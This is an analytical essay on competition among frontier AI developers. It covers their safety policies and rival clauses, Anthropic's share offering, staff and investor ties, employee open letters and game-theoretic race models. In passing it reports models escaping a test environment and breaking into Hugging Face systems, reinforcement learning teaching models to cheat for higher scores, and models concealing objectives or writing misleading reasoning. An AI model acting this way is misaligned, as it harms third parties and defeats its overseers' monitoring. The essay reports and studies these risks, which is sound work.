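Most frontier developers have also published safety policies, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy. These policies are more informative than mission statements because they describe what a company would do if safety conflicted with its other goals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all reserved the right to do less on safety if their rivals do less.

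Under its *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, OpenAI won't deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. But OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause.

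OpenAI was still using the framework in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level, which it did in cybersecurity. OpenAI had already decided the framework was too narrow. Later that month, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its new training safeguards, so the clause about rivals may change.

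Anthropic has moved further from its original position. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company's 2023 policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped this unconditional commitment in February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of those recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

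Anthropic sets four danger thresholds, and for two of them it expects to meet the recommendations it makes for the whole industry. One covers AI that could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and the other AI with enough access and autonomy to carry out dangerous sabotage. Anthropic makes no such forecast for the third, AI that could stand in for the rare experts needed to design new chemical or biological weapons. There it recommends safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat, but it commits itself to protections at least as strong as those it uses against known weapons, plus advice to policymakers. Its recommendations and commitments also differ at the fourth threshold, automated AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost,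 or if AI's contribution to research appears to double the rate of progress. Anthropic recommends that any developer at this point make a strong argument that neither hostile states nor the developer's own most senior staff could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and outside review, but does not guarantee that these will make the model safe enough.

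Anthropic calls a model that crosses this threshold "highly capable", and makes three promises that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
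| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Delay as needed until its own safety is at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

In an amended share filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for these promises because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

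The table omits the most worrying case, in which Anthropic is in a close race and one competitor is careless. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case. It says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances. Even a careful competitor could have the same effect by keeping its safety work secret, because Anthropic needs strong evidence about all its competitors. If there were five competitors, and each independently had an 80% chance of satisfying Anthropic, the chance that all five would is only about 33%.

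Google DeepMind has made the broadest reservation. In its 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework*, it argued that some safeguards would protect society only if all relevant developers provided similar protection. It added that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI, by contrast, lists conditions it would have to meet before lowering its requirements.

### How a rival clause can protect standards or lower them

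Anthropic defends these clauses by arguing that a careful company can make the world less safe by stopping alone. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence others. In the game above, this company is the developer that chooses care and gets 0. A conditional promise protects it from that outcome, so it can offer to take more care if rivals do the same.

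Such a clause might also deter carelessness. If a developer knows that its rivals will lower their safeguards in response, it can expect only a brief advantage from lowering its own. But carrying out this threat makes everyone less safe.

Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, two developers score 8, and a third releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards that score 3. If the first two have a clause like OpenAI's, both could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the third. The average would then fall from 6.3 to 3.7.

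OpenAI's condition that the overall risk must not meaningfully increase is supposed to prevent this. Whether it would work depends on the kind of danger. If a careless developer has already released a model that gives terrorists everything they need to make a weapon, a second such model may add little risk. Losing control of an AI system is different, because every poorly controlled system adds another chance of an accident. If each of five developers had an independent 2% chance of a disastrous accident, the chance of at least one would be almost 10%, yet each developer could truthfully describe its own contribution as small.

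Anthropic has made this excuse somewhat harder to use. If it decides to go ahead mainly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report, and it must explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it did to encourage regulation. Anthropic can still act on the argument, but these rules make its use more visible.

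Anthropic changed its policy even though, by its own account, the situation in which a careful developer pauses and reckless ones overtake it "has not yet arisen". Critics could fairly object that Anthropic gave up an unconditional promise just as it was becoming hard to keep. But a promise that a company would break under pressure gives its rivals little reason to trust it. An honest conditional promise may be more useful, provided that rivals can prove they have met its conditions. Without such proof, all the developers could keep their promises and still race, because each would be waiting for evidence that the others are careful.

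### Anthropic's share offering: profit against the mission, or paying for it?

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, offering 980 million at $83 each and raising about $81 billion. The Associated Press reported that the offering was the largest on record. By the end of the first day the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion, and investors who pay that much for a company expect it to grow.

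According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed but had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, so it needs much more revenue or more money from investors. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as making recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, the core of the business plan. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to rivals without recursive self-improvement, but the same development triggers the strictest recommendations in its safety policy.

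Anthropic spent about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its filing on risks to its business, Nolan reports, and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. The models have also become better at concealing their objectives, which may make it harder for Anthropic to tell whether they are safe. Insurers might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophe.

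Companies have a legal reason to list every conceivable danger in such a filing, so these warnings are weak evidence that Anthropic will act on them. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic still played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. But investors can sue over misleading statements in a filing, which makes it better evidence than a mission statement. The warnings could also help Anthropic put safety first later, since shareholders would find it harder to complain that they hadn't been warned.

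All this can be read as showing that profit overrides the mission. Felstead points out that frontier developers are private businesses with a strong incentive to beat their competitors, whatever they have declared in public. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made changes that gave them more freedom to compete. OpenAI removed its cap on returns and stopped mentioning its promise to step aside. Nine months before its share offering, Anthropic gave up its unconditional commitment to pause, and it wants most limits on pace to apply to the whole industry.

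The companies say that profit pays for the mission. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that it would need "substantial resources" and would have to be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI affected society. Altman similarly defends OpenAI's enormous purchases of computing power as a way to make AI cheap enough for everyone. Anthropic argues that a responsible developer has to stay near the frontier to do useful safety research.

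Some of the companies' decisions are hard to explain by short-term profit alone. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Eleven days after the share offering, Anthropic announced the six-week training delay. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. OpenAI's new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to act, because its models had recently escaped a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

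The evidence doesn't support the view that these companies will sacrifice nothing for safety. The harder problem is that a company that sincerely cares about safety can have nearly the same incentives as a greedy one. If Anthropic needs revenue and a place at the frontier to make AI safe, falling behind OpenAI hurts its mission as well as its shareholders. OpenAI can reason the same way about Anthropic.

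## How today's developers are connected

The leading developers of 2026 have much closer ties than most projects in the 2020 survey had. Google owns more than a tenth of Anthropic, Anthropic rents computers from Elon Musk's SpaceX, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Fitzgerald and colleagues saw links like these as a reason to expect cooperation, but some have also led to lawsuits and suspicion.

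### Staff who have worked for several rivals

Former OpenAI employees, including Amodei, founded Anthropic (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic files for IPO*), and people have moved between the developers since. Jan Leike has worked on safety at DeepMind, OpenAI and now Anthropic. John Schulman co-founded OpenAI, spent about six months at Anthropic and became chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, left to start Safe Superintelligence. Shengjia Zhao, who helped create ChatGPT, became Meta's chief scientist for AI.

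These moves could make safety cooperation easier. Leike has seen how three companies handle safety, so he can judge a promise from OpenAI better than an outsider could. If a model at one company behaved alarmingly, its safety staff would probably know whom to call at the others.

But familiarity makes *p*, the probability that a rival will be careful, more accurate, not necessarily higher. When Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that its safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and anyone at Anthropic who believed him had reason to trust OpenAI less. Anthropic's founders had also left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with it about safety. If the people most worried about safety keep leaving a company, it may become less careful.

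Staff moves also spread capabilities. A researcher who remembers which expensive experiments failed can save a new employer months of work. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce contracts that bar people from joining a competitor. Companies that are behind can therefore catch up by hiring from rivals, and companies pay a lot to do so. Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

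### Investors that own part of a competitor

When Anthropic went public in November, Amazon held 14.6% of it and Google 13.4% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). At the offering price, the stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. Both companies sell models that compete with Claude.

Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia each back both Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, and AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* dates Microsoft's first commitment to Anthropic to the following month. Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, bought $10 billion of the $26 billion in non-voting shares that Anthropic sold privately to suppliers alongside its public offering, according to Technopolis News's *Amazon and Google to hold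 nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

| Company | Investment in Anthropic | What Anthropic has agreed to buy from it | Interest in a competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% of shares | At least $110 billion of services by April 2036 | Nova models, investment in OpenAI |
| Google | 13.4% of shares | At least $121.3 billion of services by July 2033 | Gemini models |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion pledged in 2025, plus part of the private sale | $30 billion of cloud computing | Large stake in OpenAI |
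| Nvidia | Up to $10 billion pledged in 2025, plus $10 billion in the private sale | – | Investment in OpenAI |
| SpaceX | – | About $1.25 billion of computing a month until May 2029 | Grok models |

A stake in a rival should weaken the incentive to beat it, because the investor bears part of the rival's loss. The prisoner's dilemma above gives a rough idea of how large the stake would need to be. Suppose developer A owns a share *s* of developer B and counts that share of B's payoff as its own. If B is careful, A gets 3 + 3*s* by being careful and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 4*s* by being careful and 1 + *s* by going fast. In both cases, A does better by being careful only if *s* exceeds one third.

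Google's 13.4% stake in Anthropic is well short of that, as is the 23.6% that Lichtenberg says Amazon would own if it converted all its Anthropic debt into shares. Even a bigger stake would give only the investor a reason to slow down. Anthropic doesn't own part of Google, so it would have as much reason to go fast as before.

Amazon and Google have no votes with their Anthropic shares, so they can't use them to make Anthropic more careful. They own a share of its profits, which may grow faster if it hurries. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic has more reason to dislike a wasteful race between them. But Nvidia sells more chips when all the developers race, which probably matters more to it than its shares do.

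These investors may also learn things that a competitor shouldn't know. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, warned in January 2025 that these partnerships could give cloud companies access to developers' sensitive technical and business information. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the resulting conflicts were hard to anticipate or mitigate. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry as the agency's chair, said the investors' stakes created "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

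### Suppliers that could enforce an agreement or make one costlier

Frontier training takes so much computing power that its suppliers could, in theory, enforce a safety agreement. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on a limit, their cloud companies could promise to cut off whichever broke it. This kind of penalty makes cooperation stable in a prisoner's dilemma.

SpaceX has some power over Anthropic as a supplier of computing capacity. In May 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, as Axios reported in *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Chowdhry, in *Anthropic*, puts the full deal, including capacity at a second site, at nearly $45 billion over three years. Either company can end it with 90 days' notice. SpaceX could therefore withdraw fairly quickly if it thought Anthropic was being reckless, or simply because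 it wanted the machines for Grok.

Musk said of Anthropic that "nobody set off my evil detector", but analysts told Fortune (2026) that the deal had more to do with SpaceX's need for a prominent customer for its share offering than with trust. If they are right, rivals can do a lot of business together without trusting each other more on safety.

No single supplier could stop Anthropic. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* points out that Anthropic has deliberately spread its computing across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. Several suppliers would have to act together, and an agreement among large companies to cut off a competitor would raise obvious antitrust problems.

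The supply contracts also make slowing down more expensive. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon the amounts in the table whether or not it uses the computers. These payments average about $2.3 billion a month over the length of the contracts. A short pause in training needn't waste this money, since Anthropic could use the machines to serve customers or do safety research. A slowdown of several years would be harder to afford, because Anthropic bought the computing power expecting its revenue to keep growing.

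Some contracts limit how far rival developers can share suppliers. One of OpenAI's suppliers told investors in the *Risk Factors* section of a filing that its agreement with OpenAI restricts it from selling certain products to named competitors or collaborating with them. If such clauses became common, a supplier that served one developer would be less able to act as a neutral enforcer for all of them.

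Anthropic also depends on its competitors for sales. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep a fee and so have a reason to want Claude to do well. The arrangement also lets them see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, and having to reveal these may make Anthropic more guarded about its research.

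### Methods in common

Developers build their models in similar ways, partly because their researchers used to publish more freely. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The same year, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Leike, showed how to train AI systems on people's judgements of how the systems behaved. This became a standard way to make chatbots more helpful and less harmful. Companies still share some technical standards. In 2024, Anthropic released a protocol for connecting AI models to other software, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the next year.

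If two companies train their models in the same way, a safety problem that one discovers probably affects the other, and a solution probably helps both. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes two such problems. First, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, can teach the model to cheat for a higher score. Second, researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions, but the most advanced models write down less of their reasoning and sometimes produce a misleading version. Neither company gains much if the other fails to solve these problems, so work on them is closer to a stag hunt than most of the race is.

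Shared methods also spread capabilities. Google's transformer paper helped all of the company's current competitors. Developers can also copy each other without permission through distillation, which means training one model on many of another model's answers. Willison quotes Anthropic's call for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations". A company that fears such copying has a reason to limit access to its models, including access that outsiders might want for safety research.

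### How shared history turns into disputes

Musk is one of the strongest and most hostile links between the developers. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015, gave it tens of millions of dollars, left its board in 2018 and launched xAI in 2023. By the surveys' method, he would probably count as a connection between the two companies. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, claiming that Altman and others had broken a promise to run it as a non-profit for the public good. OpenAI countersued in 2025 and accused him of harassing it to benefit his own AI company.

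The dispute between Musk and OpenAI is partly about a goal they once shared. Each accuses the other of using the public interest as cover for ambition. If Musk now asked OpenAI to slow down for safety, OpenAI would probably see this as another attempt to help a competitor.

In a separate case in September 2025, xAI accused OpenAI of hiring xAI employees to obtain trade secrets about Grok and xAI's data centres. OpenAI denied this. A federal judge dismissed the first version of the complaint in February 2026 because it didn't allege misconduct by OpenAI itself. Even an unsuccessful suit can discourage cooperation, because engineers who might have told a former colleague about a failed training run now have to consider whether a lawyer will read the message.

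In September 2026, a dispute arose over OpenAI's AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Live Science (September 2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reported Buckmaster's claim that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denied seeing that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool during the previous two months, but OpenAI said those prompts couldn't have influenced its model.

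OpenAI may well be right, but outsiders can't easily check, because OpenAI holds the records of how it trained and prompted its model. The same problem would arise in a joint evaluation if the tester later released a model similar to the one it had examined. The other company might suspect copying even if there had been none.

### The July 2026 letter

Employees of rival companies can also act together. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand of them published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI capabilities might soon grow faster than people could understand or control, and that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to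 slow down yet.

The letter came a week after OpenAI revealed the break-in at Hugging Face. It had 1,134 signatures at the end of the first day, nearly a quarter of them anonymous, according to a copy of the signatory list that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison later counted 1,324. The percentages below come from an estimate that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The estimate uses slightly higher signature counts and staff numbers from LinkedIn.

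| Employer | Signatures in the saved list | Estimated share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | – |

Many signatories were senior, including Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google's head of AI safety Anca Dragan, and Zhao at Meta. Mowshowitz noticed that SpaceX was conspicuously absent.

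The letter is good evidence that people at rival companies share a worry about the pace of AI. It is weaker evidence that employees were pushing their employers to do something new, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Altman says in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that OpenAI helped shape the wording. Meta's position was quite different. On the day Zhao signed, Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", as The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so his opinion is a much better guide than Zhao's to what Meta will do.

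The signatories also disagreed about what should happen next. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. A colleague, Vie McCoy, opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They could all sign because they were asking for tools that someone might use later.

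An earlier statement that demanded more got much less support. In October 2025, campaigners called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe, and strong public support. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists only six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI among the signatories. The Hugging Face break-in and nine months of rapid progress came between the two statements, so the later one's softer wording should not be credited with the whole difference. Still, probably far more people want the option of slowing down than would accept a ban.

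The small percentages in the table don't mean that everyone else disagreed. LinkedIn's staff numbers include salespeople and recruiters who may never have seen the letter, and the blog post *We Should Slow Down* is by a supporter who missed the letter while on vacation. Anthropic's higher share also doesn't prove that its staff are the most worried, because their chief executive had signed, which made it easier for them to sign too.

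### Staff support for Anthropic against the Pentagon

A dispute earlier in 2026 better tested whether employees can change what their companies do. On 27 February, President Trump issued an order against Anthropic over its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk (The Next Web, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*).

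Employees at Google and OpenAI responded with a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They urged their leaders to "put aside their differences" and keep refusing the same two uses, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. The letter had more than 200 signatures when Axios covered it in *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and nearly 900 by 10 March. Most of the early signatures came from Google employees.

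The signatories described their situation almost as a stag hunt. They wrote, in a passage Reece (2026) quotes, that the government was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in. They added, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." They hoped that signing publicly would make each company more confident that the other would also refuse.

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI seemed to accept terms that Anthropic had rejected. Google signed a classified deal in April while its researchers were protesting (Bloomberg Government, *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). More than 600 Google employees sent their chief executive a letter of objection on the day of the signing,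 according to The Decoder. Google's contract allowed "any lawful government purpose", and the company agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request, whereas OpenAI had kept control of its own safeguards.

The employees also supported Anthropic in court, and this time their side won. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* reports that 37 people signed the brief, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. They signed in a personal capacity, although the headline suggests that the companies filed it. A federal judge later ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic.

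While hundreds of employees were declaring solidarity with a rival, relations worsened between the chief executives, who would have to negotiate any agreement. Amodei called OpenAI's approach to its deal "safety theater" and Altman's public statements "straight up lies". Altman said it was "bad for society" when companies abandoned democratic norms because they disliked who was in power.

This was close to the case in the game where one developer is careful and another goes fast. Anthropic refused alone and lost its government contracts, while OpenAI got a deal. But Anthropic could bear the loss, since its share offering still succeeded nine months later. A refusal that let a rival build much stronger models first might do far more harm to the developer that refused.

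Staff protests have worked before. In 2018, Google decided not to renew its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after hundreds of employees signed a letter and several resigned. Nolan (2026) contrasts this with Google's military deals in 2026. Resignations may partly explain the difference, because losing skilled people hurts a company much more than receiving a signed letter. However, OpenAI kept its 2026 deal even after its hardware leader, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over it.

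### What staff opinion can predict

By November, some employees wanted more than the tools requested in the July letter. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

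These people were in a position to know, but someone who is alarmed has more reason to talk to a journalist than someone who isn't, so the report can't show what most employees think. The companies' replies were more measured. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic agreed that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage.

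Signing a statement doesn't reliably show what a company will do when slowing down becomes expensive. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky said of the July signatories, "It is their company. They could just stop." His criticism is a little unfair, since most of them don't run a company, and a developer in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely want a joint slowdown while refusing to slow down alone. But it does give a reason to discount what chief executives sign. In March 2023, Musk both signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and registered xAI as a company.

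Employees have more influence if they are willing to leave, and skilled AI researchers can usually find another job quickly. With Anthropic's share offering, staff who can sell their shares can afford to resign, but those who keep them lose money if the company slows down.

They may be most useful for verification. If two developers agreed to stop a certain kind of training and one cheated, hundreds of its staff might know, and some would probably tell someone. The number of people who talked to Mills suggests that such secrets are hard to keep. Both the threat to resign and the risk of leaks will weaken as AI does more of the work. Anthropic said in June that Claude was already writing more than 80% of its code, and a secret training run is easier to hide when it needs fewer people.

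## What game theory and role-play exercises predict

The hope of cooperation in the surveys rested partly on a race model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Developers in the model choose how much care to take, which is more realistic than the all-or-nothing choice in the games above. The model can also be solved by hand, which gives a clearer idea of when shared goals, location and links would make a race safer.

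### How much safety a leader can afford

The model has four rules:

- Each team has a capability and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, and only its AI matters.
- That AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

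Enmity, written *e*, measures how much a team minds a rival's safe success. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

If two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader, ahead by *d*, picks safety level *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *d*. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower, because the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the follower values that success at 1 − *e*. Overtaking is worth just under *s* − *d*, which is the follower's own chance of success. The follower therefore overtakes if *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

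So the leader can afford a safety level of *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2, it produces these results:

| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, a leader that tried for a safety level of 0.6 would lose the race, because the follower would get almost 0.4 by undercutting it and only 0.3 by waiting. The winning AI would then be less safe than if the leader had settled for 0.4. A smaller lead reduces safety as much as greater enmity does. If the lead in that row shrinks to 0.1, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being undercut is 0.2.

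To get an overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. They then find the equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing its safety level alone. If µ is large, skill mostly decides the race and cutting safety gains little. If µ is close to 0, the only equilibrium has no precautions at all. For µ = 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster, depending on what the teams know:

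| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety. A team that knows neither has to pick one safety level for all situations. Such ignorance seemed fairly realistic in 2013, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today's developers test their models constantly and publish many of the scores, so they are probably between the other two columns.

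Learning about rivals as well can raise or lower the risk, depending on the model's parameters. At an enmity of 0.5, it lowers the risk for two teams from 56% to 42%. But if skill matters more (µ = 2), it raises the risk from 19% to 23%.

### Shared goals, location and links in the model

Shared goals lower the enmity between teams, *e*. For two teams that know each other's capabilities, halving *e* from its maximum cuts the risk from 67% to 42%. But *e* also depends on money and prestige, so companies with identical missions can still hate to lose.

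The teams in the model also agree about how safe the leader is, but real developers often don't. Suppose the follower thinks the leader's AI is only half as likely to succeed as the leader claims. Letting the leader win is then worth half as much to the follower, so it undercuts the leader on safety sooner. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.2, the leader could maintain complete safety if the follower believed its claim, but only one third of that level if the follower doesn't. Distrust makes the follower act as if its enmity were 0.6 rather than 0.2. Anthropic may be in roughly the follower's position towards OpenAI.

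The model does not include location, but it does include the number of teams, which governments could reduce by merging teams or limiting how many may build AGI. At an enmity of 0.5, when every team knows the others' capabilities, going from five teams to two cuts the risk from 67% to 42%. But if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

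Governments could also set a minimum safety level. At full enmity, a leader with a lead of 0.2 can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without letting the follower overtake it. If no team may go below 0.5, the leader can raise its level to 0.7, because the follower could overtake it only by breaking the rule. The leader loses this protection if a team outside the government's reach is close enough to overtake it by choosing a lower safety level.

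Links between projects can both increase and reduce safety. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging into joint projects, all of which could reduce enmity. But staff moves and shared research also reveal capabilities and help the follower catch up. If a partnership lowered enmity from 0.5 to 0.4 but halved the lead from 0.2 to 0.1, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.4 to 0.25, making the race more dangerous even though the companies had become friendlier.

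The effect of a link between projects therefore depends on what it reveals. If a joint evaluation convinces the follower that the leader's precautions are real, the follower has less reason to undercut the leader on safety. If the evaluation mainly shows the follower how close it is to the leader, it could have the opposite effect. Testers with access to an unreleased model would probably learn about both the leader's precautions and the size of the gap.

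### What later models change

In the Armstrong model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption for states competing to deploy a dangerous military technology. It finds that races are usually more dangerous when small leads make a big difference to who wins. If AI companies in second and third place can still do good business, as they do now, their race should be less dangerous than the Armstrong model implies. If the first company to automate AI research pulls away from the rest, the race could be nearly as dangerous as the model implies.

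Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that revealing capabilities makes rivals compete less if the gap between them turns out to be wide, and harder if it turns out to be narrow. If the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity (*d*/*e*), then at an enmity of 0.5, a leader that turns out to be ahead by 0.5 can maintain complete safety, while one that is ahead by 0.1 can maintain a level of only 0.2. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so openness about capabilities is more likely to reveal a narrow gap and make them compete harder.

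*Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of competing states, predicts that a moderately hostile laggard will hold back from using a risky technology until it has caught up. In this model, the danger comes from rivals that are both close and highly hostile.

Leaders may be able to trade technology for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement because both sides prefer to keep it. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, it works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A lead of a few months may well be too small, since the laggard could soon discover most of what the leader had to offer.

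The other big simplification is that each team chooses only once. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds, in which simulated developers compete in pairs and copy the strategies that earn the most. A careful developer moves at speed 1, while a fast one moves at speed *v* but has a probability *r* of losing everything. The first to finish wins a large prize, which the two split if they tie.

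In a short race, the prize matters far more than anything the developers earn along the way. Payoffs can then be measured as a share of the prize per unit of time, scaled so that a careful developer that wins alone gets 1. Two careful developers get ½ each. Two fast ones get *v*(1 − *r*)/2 each, because they finish *v* times as fast but lose everything with probability *r*. Both therefore do better if both are careful, provided *r* is above 1 − 1/*v*. But a careful developer gets nothing against a fast one, which gets *v*(1 − *r*). If a rival is equally likely to be careful or fast, being careful gives the higher expected payoff only when *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*).

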